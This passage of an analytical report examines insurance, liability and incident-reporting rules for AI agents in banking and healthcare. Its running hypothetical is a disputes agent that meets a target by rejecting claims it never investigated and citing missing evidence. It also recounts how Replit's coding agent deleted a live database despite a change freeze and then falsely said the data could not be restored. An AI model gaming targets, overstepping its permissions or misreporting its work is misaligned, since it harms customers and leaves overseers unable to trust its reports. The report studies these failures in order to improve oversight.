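"Arising out of" could be read broadly. Suppose an agent drafts the maintenance instructions for a lift, an engineer corrects and approves them, and someone is hurt. The insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, and the firm that it arose out of the engineer's decision. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over coverage. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) said that as of July there was no leading court case to settle such questions.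 She had seen more insurers file with state regulators for permission to use the forms, but a Verisk executive who helped write the forms did not know how many insurers had adopted them.

The disputes bank would probably care more about exclusions in errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. Wrongly rejected claims would normally fall under this insurance because they cause financial loss, not injury. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for these policies and for policies that protect directors. According to Insurance Journal, it extends to any use or development of AI and to related breaches of legal duties. A bank with that wording might have no cover for its agent's decisions. It could not expect much from its suppliers either, since vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees, according to American Banker.

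The Verisk executive argues that without exclusions, insurers might refuse to cover a client at all. That is plausible, but an insurer that excludes AI has no further reason to ask how a client tests it. Many policies still don't mention AI. Fenwick compares this with the early years of cyber insurance, when older policies neither included nor excluded hacking. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that this omission could lead to disputed claims. Such policies might pay out, but their insurers have probably not priced the risk or asked for any tests.

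### Policies sold for agents

Some insurers now sell the AI cover that others are removing. Cowbell, a US insurer, will offer smaller businesses a policy for AI agents from January 2027. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), which relays the company's own description, an "AI Incident" triggers cover, such as when an agent exceeds its authorized scope, acts without a required approval, exposes data, produces inaccurate or unsafe output, or fails to stay within established controls. The policy may pay for investigating the incident, correcting the output, money sent by mistake, runaway usage charges, and legal claims.

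The sofa case might not qualify. The agent had authority to reject claims without approval. If the firm had a written rule that the agent must contact the shop first, the agent failed to operate within established controls. Without such a rule, the firm would have to argue that a letter citing "insufficient evidence" was inaccurate. The policy could therefore encourage firms to write down what their agents must do. Its cover for lost funds would apply to a refund sent to a fraudster but not to one the firm wrongly withheld, although the policy may extend to regulatory proceedings and some payments to consumers.

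Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that has raised $10 million, wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. Harbor would then see far more than an underwriter can learn from an application form. But this is still a plan from a company seeking customers, and to block an agent from skipping an investigation, Harbor would have to recognize the omission as a bad action.

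### Pricing with little data

Underwriters normally set prices from past claims, but agents have produced few. If an insurer covered 100 firms for a year without a loss, the true annual loss rate could be as high as about 3%, by the same arithmetic that applies to test cases. At £5 million a loss, the expected annual cost would be up to £150,000 per firm, though the right figure might be a tenth of that. Older records are also a poor guide, because firms replace their models and give their agents new powers every few months.

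Erin Kenneally argues in Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Her company, DLTASKOP, aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI, so she profits if insurers think they lack data. But the exclusions suggest that they do lack it, because an insurer that could price the risk confidently would have less reason to exclude it.

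Testing can partly make up for the lack of past claims. An underwriter who learns that an agent skips investigations in 30% of runs with a tight target can use that to judge the risk before anyone sues. But a rival insurer that asks for no tests may win the client with a shorter form and a lower price, at least until losses occur.

Shared models create a separate problem that testing one firm at a time won't solve. Suppose an insurer covers 200 banks, each with a 2% chance a year of a £5 million loss. It should expect four losses a year, totalling £20 million. If the losses are independent, as boiler explosions largely were, the chance of more than ten in one year is below 1 in 300. Now suppose all 200 banks use the same model, and the only danger is a faulty update that affects them all. The average is still £20 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and £1 billion in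 about one year in 50.

Real portfolios would fall between these extremes, since banks give the same model different instructions and adopt updates at different times. An insurer could limit its total cover for users of any one model, much as insurers limit how many houses they cover on one flood plain. It would have to ask every client which model its agents run on, and it would reach the limit soonest for the most widely used models.

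## Incident reports and the duty to make them

Internal auditors can find the claims that a disputes agent rejected without investigation, but they report to the bank's board. Whether anyone outside the bank learns of the problem depends largely on which events the law requires it to report. Suppose the agent wrongly closes five disputes a day for 80 days before anyone notices. That makes 400 disputes, each worth about 600 pounds, dollars or euros, depending on where the bank is. Nobody has hacked anything, and no service has been interrupted.

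| Rule | What firms report | To whom, and how fast | Is the report public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banks' 36-hour rule | Incidents that materially disrupt the bank, or are reasonably likely to | The bank's main federal regulator, within 36 hours of deciding that the incident qualifies | No |
| EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Major technology or payment incidents | The national financial supervisor, within four hours of classifying the incident as major and normally within 24 hours of discovering it | No, but EU authorities publish yearly totals |
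| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | A national authority, within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and some other cases | No general duty to publish |
| US medical device reports | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | The FDA or the manufacturer, within 10 working days for hospitals and usually 30 days for manufacturers | Yes, with some details removed |
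| US patient safety organizations | Whatever a hospital chooses to share | The organization, with no deadline | No |

### The American 36-hour rule

In *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021), the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC chose to cover accidents as well as attacks, so a bank must report a failed software upgrade that locks large numbers of customers out of their accounts.

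To be reportable, an event must cause actual harm to an information system or the information in it. It must also materially disrupt or degrade the bank's operations, or be reasonably likely to do so, for instance by cutting off a material portion of its customers or causing a loss that is material to the bank as a whole.

The 400 disputes might pass the first test, because the bank's records now cite missing evidence that nobody tried to obtain. They would almost certainly fail the second, because a bank that handles 10,000 disputes a day has many customers, and $240,000 is a tiny sum to it. The agencies' seven examples of reportable incidents, which include long outages, disabling hacks and ransomware, are also quite unlike this case.

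The agencies had proposed a wider rule that covered potential harm and violations of a bank's own security or acceptable-use policies. They dropped both after banks and others objected that the definition was too broad, so the rule now covers only incidents that cause actual harm and excludes near misses. The 36 hours start only when the bank determines that a reportable incident has occurred, so they never start for an incident the bank misses because it doesn't examine its rejected claims.

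The rule suits its purpose of warning regulators about outages and attacks before they spread. It wasn't written for a system that keeps running and makes bad decisions, so a lack of notices is very weak evidence that banks' agents behave well.

Companies that perform services subject to the Bank Service Company Act must also notify their bank customers of a material disruption or degradation lasting four hours or more. If a model update made the disputes agent error-prone for a week, the bank could argue that the service it received had degraded, but it is unclear whether the Act covers supplying a model.

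### DORA and the British rules

DORA has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and most other regulated financial firms in the EU. Chapter I of the act defines an "ICT-related incident" (ICT stands for information and communication technology) as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. The disputes case probably doesn't fit this definition, because the systems were secure.

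Banks must also report major payment-related incidents, "whether ICT-related or not" (text as reproduced on the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter I* page). These are unplanned events that harm payment-related data or services. A bank could argue that handling disputes is not a payment-related service, but a supervisor could reasonably disagree, because the customer is trying to get a payment back.

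The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets out when an incident is major. It must affect a critical service, which includes any financial service that requires authorization. Unless a malicious intruder is involved, it must also pass at least two thresholds. Four of them matter here:

- **Customers and transactions.** The 400 disputes fall far short, because the incident would have to affect more than 10% of the service's clients or daily transactions, or more than 100,000 clients.
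- **Duration.** The incident lasted 80 days, and the threshold is 24 hours.
- **Reputation.** The incident passes if several customers complain, if the media report it, or if it leaves the bank unable to meet regulatory requirements.
- **Cost.** The threshold is €100,000, including compensation to customers and extra staff time.

Repaying all 400 customers would cost the bank €240,000. The incident would then pass the thresholds for both duration and cost, and the bank would have to report it. If the bank left the claims closed and nobody complained, it could argue that the incident passed only the duration threshold. A bank that repays its customers is therefore more likely to have to report, which is an unfortunate incentive not to repay them. Splitting the case into 400 small incidents wouldn't necessarily spare the bank from reporting, because most firms must check every month whether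 repeated incidents with the same apparent root cause add up to a major one.

The bank must also report major incidents to its senior managers and tell the board about the impact, the response and any new controls, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*. If a major incident affects clients' financial interests, DORA requires the bank to tell them without undue delay. This duty may be the most useful one for the customer with the missing sofa, because she would learn that the bank had never investigated her claim.

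British banks have a vaguer duty that is probably more likely to apply. Under the FCA's Principle 11, a firm must tell the regulator about anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told. If 400 customers were wrongly refused their money because of a target set by managers, the bank would very likely have to report it. However, the FCA would not normally publish the notice, and a bank that thought the matter minor might never send one.

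### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page, and the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives the same month. The July 2026 amendments didn't change that date, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the amendments postponed the rules that classify them, so in practice it seems to have nothing to apply to until December 2027.

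Even then, Article 73 probably won't cover the disputes agent, because payment disputes aren't a high-risk use. The bank's credit agent is a better test case. Suppose it wrongly rejects 400 loan applicants over missing payslips that it never asked for.

A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), financial firms that already report under DORA would report only breaches of fundamental rights.

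The Commission reads that category narrowly, as significant interference with rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a credit scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. The bank would probably have to report if most of the 400 rejected applicants had foreign names, but probably not if they were a cross-section of the public.

The draft is broader about causes. Its examples of incidents and malfunctions include "unexpected system behaviour", which could well cover an agent that takes a shortcut to meet a target. But it leaves out harm caused by unexpected errors by a system's users. A bank might argue that the managers who set an unrealistic target made such an error, although the bank would also be the provider that designed the agent.

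After reporting a serious incident, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes without first telling the authorities. The Commission's examples include changing settings and modifying logs. Firms would be wise to follow this rule even if it doesn't apply to them. A bank that discovers the 400 disputes should delete the 95% target at once to protect its customers. But if it keeps no copy of the old instructions, nobody can rerun the cases with and without the target to find out what went wrong.

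Reports about a bank's credit agent would normally go to the bank's financial supervisor, which acts as the AI Act authority for systems directly connected with financial services. The supervisor must protect confidential business information, so the report would join the bank's other confidential supervisory files. State laws in California and New York also require developers of the largest models to report incidents, but those laws don't extend this duty to a bank that licenses a model.

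### Hospitals and engineering firms

The equivalent case in a hospital would be 400 sets of discharge papers that omit a pending blood test. If the discharge agent were a medical device, the hospital would have to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer about any death the agent may have caused, and tell the manufacturer about any serious injury it may have caused. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. A hospital that qualified as the manufacturer of its own agent might therefore have to report the omissions even if no patient was harmed.

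The FDA publishes device reports in an online database called MAUDE, the most public of the American systems in the table. But the discharge agent probably isn't a device, so none of these duties would apply and MAUDE would have no record of the case.

The hospital could still report voluntarily to a patient safety organization, a body that collects and analyses reports from many hospitals. Under a 2005 federal law, the reports and the analysis are privileged, so a patient's lawyer generally can't obtain them or use them in court. The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical records, so she could prove that the blood test was missing from her own papers, but she might never learn about the other 399.

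Few general rules require an engineering firm to report a design error that someone catches in time. England has an exception for high-rise residential buildings, where designers and builders must report structural or fire safety risks that could kill or seriously injure a significant number of people, even if the flaw exists only in the design. If an agent used an office load to design a storage floor in such a building, and the beams could have collapsed as a result, the firm might have to report the error even if no one had ordered the steel yet.

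### Six cases from the public record

Outsiders learn of incidents mostly from lawsuits, regulators' announcements and the press. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, collects reports that people submit, usually based on news articles. The OECD's incident monitor automatically finds news stories about incidents. The OECD uses "incident" for an event that caused harm and "hazard" for one that could have, which is close to the distinction between an incident and a near miss.

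One of the best-known cases involving an agent occurred in July 2025 at SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for software founders. Its founder, Jason Lemkin, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. It also told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored.

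Lemkin described the episode on social media as it happened. Replit's chief executive apologized and announced changes, including separating test databases from live ones. Most of what the public knows about it comes from these two men.

The agent broke a direct order, which fits part of the definition of misaligned behaviour. But deleting the records did nothing to advance its task, so it may have been a mistake. The agent said it had panicked, which is poor evidence of the cause. Either way, its permissions were too broad, since an agent without write access to the live database could not have deleted the records.

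naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, used a model called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. Reporters at the health news site STAT revealed in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the model's estimate. Families sued that November. UnitedHealth said the tool was a guide and did not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed some claims but let others, including breach of contract, proceed. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

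The families alleged that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so even if both numbers are right, the 90% is not the tool's error rate. The reversals would be fewer than 2 in every 1,000 denials, and they don't show how many of the others were wrong.

The tool predicts a number and is not an agent. If STAT's account is correct, the main cause was poor supervision, and the case closely resembles that of the hypothetical bank with its 95% target. Here, though, people rather than software were under pressure to meet a target.

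Earnest Operations, an American student lender, agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle an investigation by the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged that it had not adequately tested its AI lending model for discrimination. The model's inputs included the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which the attorney general said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

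This was also a statistical model, not an agent. The alleged cause was poor supervision, and comparing approval rates between groups could have revealed the problem. No applicant could have seen the pattern from a single rejection letter, so finding it took an investigator with access to the lender's records.

In 2025 *Fortune* reported that a patient in London had received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening although he didn't have diabetes. An AI tool had summarized his record at a medical practice and added a false diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, along with suspected heart disease. He had seen a doctor about tonsillitis. The summary also gave a fictional address for the hospital.

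A health service representative told the magazine that a staff member had spotted the mistakes but got distracted and saved the wrong version. The false diagnosis was an ordinary failure that the human check did not stop. The practice had bought the tool, an assistant, from a supplier rather than building its own agent. The error came to light only because it led to a letter that the patient knew was wrong. If the tool had left out a real diagnosis, he would have received no letter and might have suspected nothing.

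In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a discounted bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this. Moffatt kept a screenshot and took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, which awarded him about C$812 in February 2024. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

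The chatbot made an ordinary mistake and could only reply in text. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it fits the opinion article in American Banker, which says courts are holding organizations liable for the systems they deploy. Courts will probably have little sympathy for a bank that blames the model when its agent wrongly rejects a claim.

Deloitte charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a 2025 report on the computer system the government uses to penalize welfare recipients who miss their obligations. An academic, Chris Rudge, noticed that the report cited research that did not exist and misquoted a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a licensed OpenAI model, and refunded the last instalment of its fee.

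Deloitte's reviewers missed this ordinary failure. It is weak evidence of how a bank or hospital runs an agent, because consultancy staff were using a model to help write a document. But the report was itself an independent review of an automated system, so the failure is also a small warning about assurance. A bank that hires outsiders to assess its disputes agent should ask how they use AI and who checks their work.

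Only one of the six cases involved an agent, which SaaStr had bought. None of the cases was an attack or involved an engineering firm. UnitedHealth's and Earnest's systems had the effects most like those of the disputes agent, although neither system was built on a general-purpose language model.

Banks have some experience with agents that other people control. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported in October 2026 that banks had detected customers' personal AI agents active inside the customers' accounts. These agents pose a different problem from the ones a bank builds, because the bank did not write their instructions and cannot inspect their logs.

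### Why counts cannot give a rate

Counts of such cases don't reliably show whether AI is becoming more or less dangerous. American Banker cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that the number of US lawsuits related to generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, to nearly 11 times the earlier figure. The article doesn't give the number of lawsuits in either year. Many suits over generative AI are copyright claims against the companies that train models, which have nothing to do with how a hospital or bank uses one.

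A count of failures also needs a denominator, such as the number of decisions that agents made. Suppose newspapers reported 12 failures of banks' agents in one year and 24 in the next, while the number of decisions grew tenfold. Reported failures per decision would have fallen by 80%, even though the count doubled. No public body collects the number of decisions, so nobody can calculate the real rate.

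Many failures are never counted. A bank that refunds an angry customer may ask for silence in return. If a case looks likely to go to court, the bank's lawyers may commission the investigation themselves, and legal privilege can then keep the findings secret. In the disputes case, most of the 400 customers would not know they had anything to complain about.

The press covers the remaining failures selectively and prefers those that make a good story. Air Canada's chatbot made news around the world after costing the airline C$812, while a bank that quietly repaid €240,000 to 400 customers might not be covered even in the trade press. Newsrooms also find it easier to report on something visible, like an absurd letter or a deleted database, than on an investigation that never took place. Press coverage therefore probably underrepresents misaligned behaviour in pursuit of a business target, though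 nobody knows by how much.

Even mandatory reports have some of these problems. The FDA warns that its public device reports can't be used to calculate how often a device fails, because reports may be incomplete or unverified and many events go unreported. Incident records are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. One well-documented case shows that a failure is possible, and a bank can then test its own agent for it.

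### Confidential sharing and the aviation model

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of approach instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

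The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 with funding from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in reports of mistakes and close calls. NASA removes names and other identifying details, warns the industry about urgent hazards, and publishes many of the reports in a searchable public database.

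Three features make people willing to report. NASA has no power to punish anyone. The FAA has agreed not to use the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. And a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it.

A similar system could have alerted other banks to the 95% target, much as a shared warning could have helped TWA's pilots. The industry groups that the FSB recommends would have the same purpose. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, started an AI incident-sharing scheme in 2024 with partners including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and the hospital company HCA Healthcare. The scheme grew out of MITRE's work on attacks against AI systems, so it may attract more reports of prompt injection than of agents that cut corners.

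These schemes depend mainly on companies to report, while NASA's aviation system takes reports directly from individuals. A company's lawyers have good reasons to oppose reporting, especially while customers could still sue. An engineer on the disputes team who noticed the uninvestigated claims might be much more willing to report them, if she could do so safely.

The main objection to confidential reporting is that it protects firms from public scrutiny. Patient safety organizations offer some evidence on both sides. In 2019 the inspector general of the US health department reported that 59% of general hospitals worked with one and that nearly all of those found it valuable, though this does not show that their patients were safer. National data from the programme first appeared that same year, 14 years after Congress passed the law that gave hospitals legal protection.

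Confidentiality would also be harder to maintain in banking than in aviation. Airlines operate thousands of flights a day, so a report without names is difficult to trace to one of them. Only a few banks in a country handle 10,000 disputes a day, so competitors could probably guess which one had filed a report. Banks also worry about what happens to information they hand over. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, notes that a binding rule requires banks to report a serious breach within 36 hours, whereas regulators' promise to tell banks within 72 hours about breaches at the regulators themselves is in an unenforceable memo.

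The objection is strongest when customers or patients have already suffered harm. In aviation, such cases aren't confidential, because the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents separately and publishes reports that name the airline. Confidentiality mainly covers mistakes and close calls that would otherwise remain unknown, so the public loses little by it.

The same division seems sensible for agents. If the bank discovered the shortcut in a test before launch, it could report it confidentially, and other banks would benefit. Once the agent had wrongly closed 400 disputes, the bank should have to tell the 400 customers and its regulator, whatever it shared with other firms. Since 2014, hospitals in England have had a similar legal duty to tell patients about incidents that caused significant harm. A regulator could also publish a summary of the target, the shortcut and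 how the bank found it. Naming the bank would put more pressure on it to improve but might discourage others from looking for the same problem, so it may be better to name only firms that hid what they knew or failed to repay their customers.
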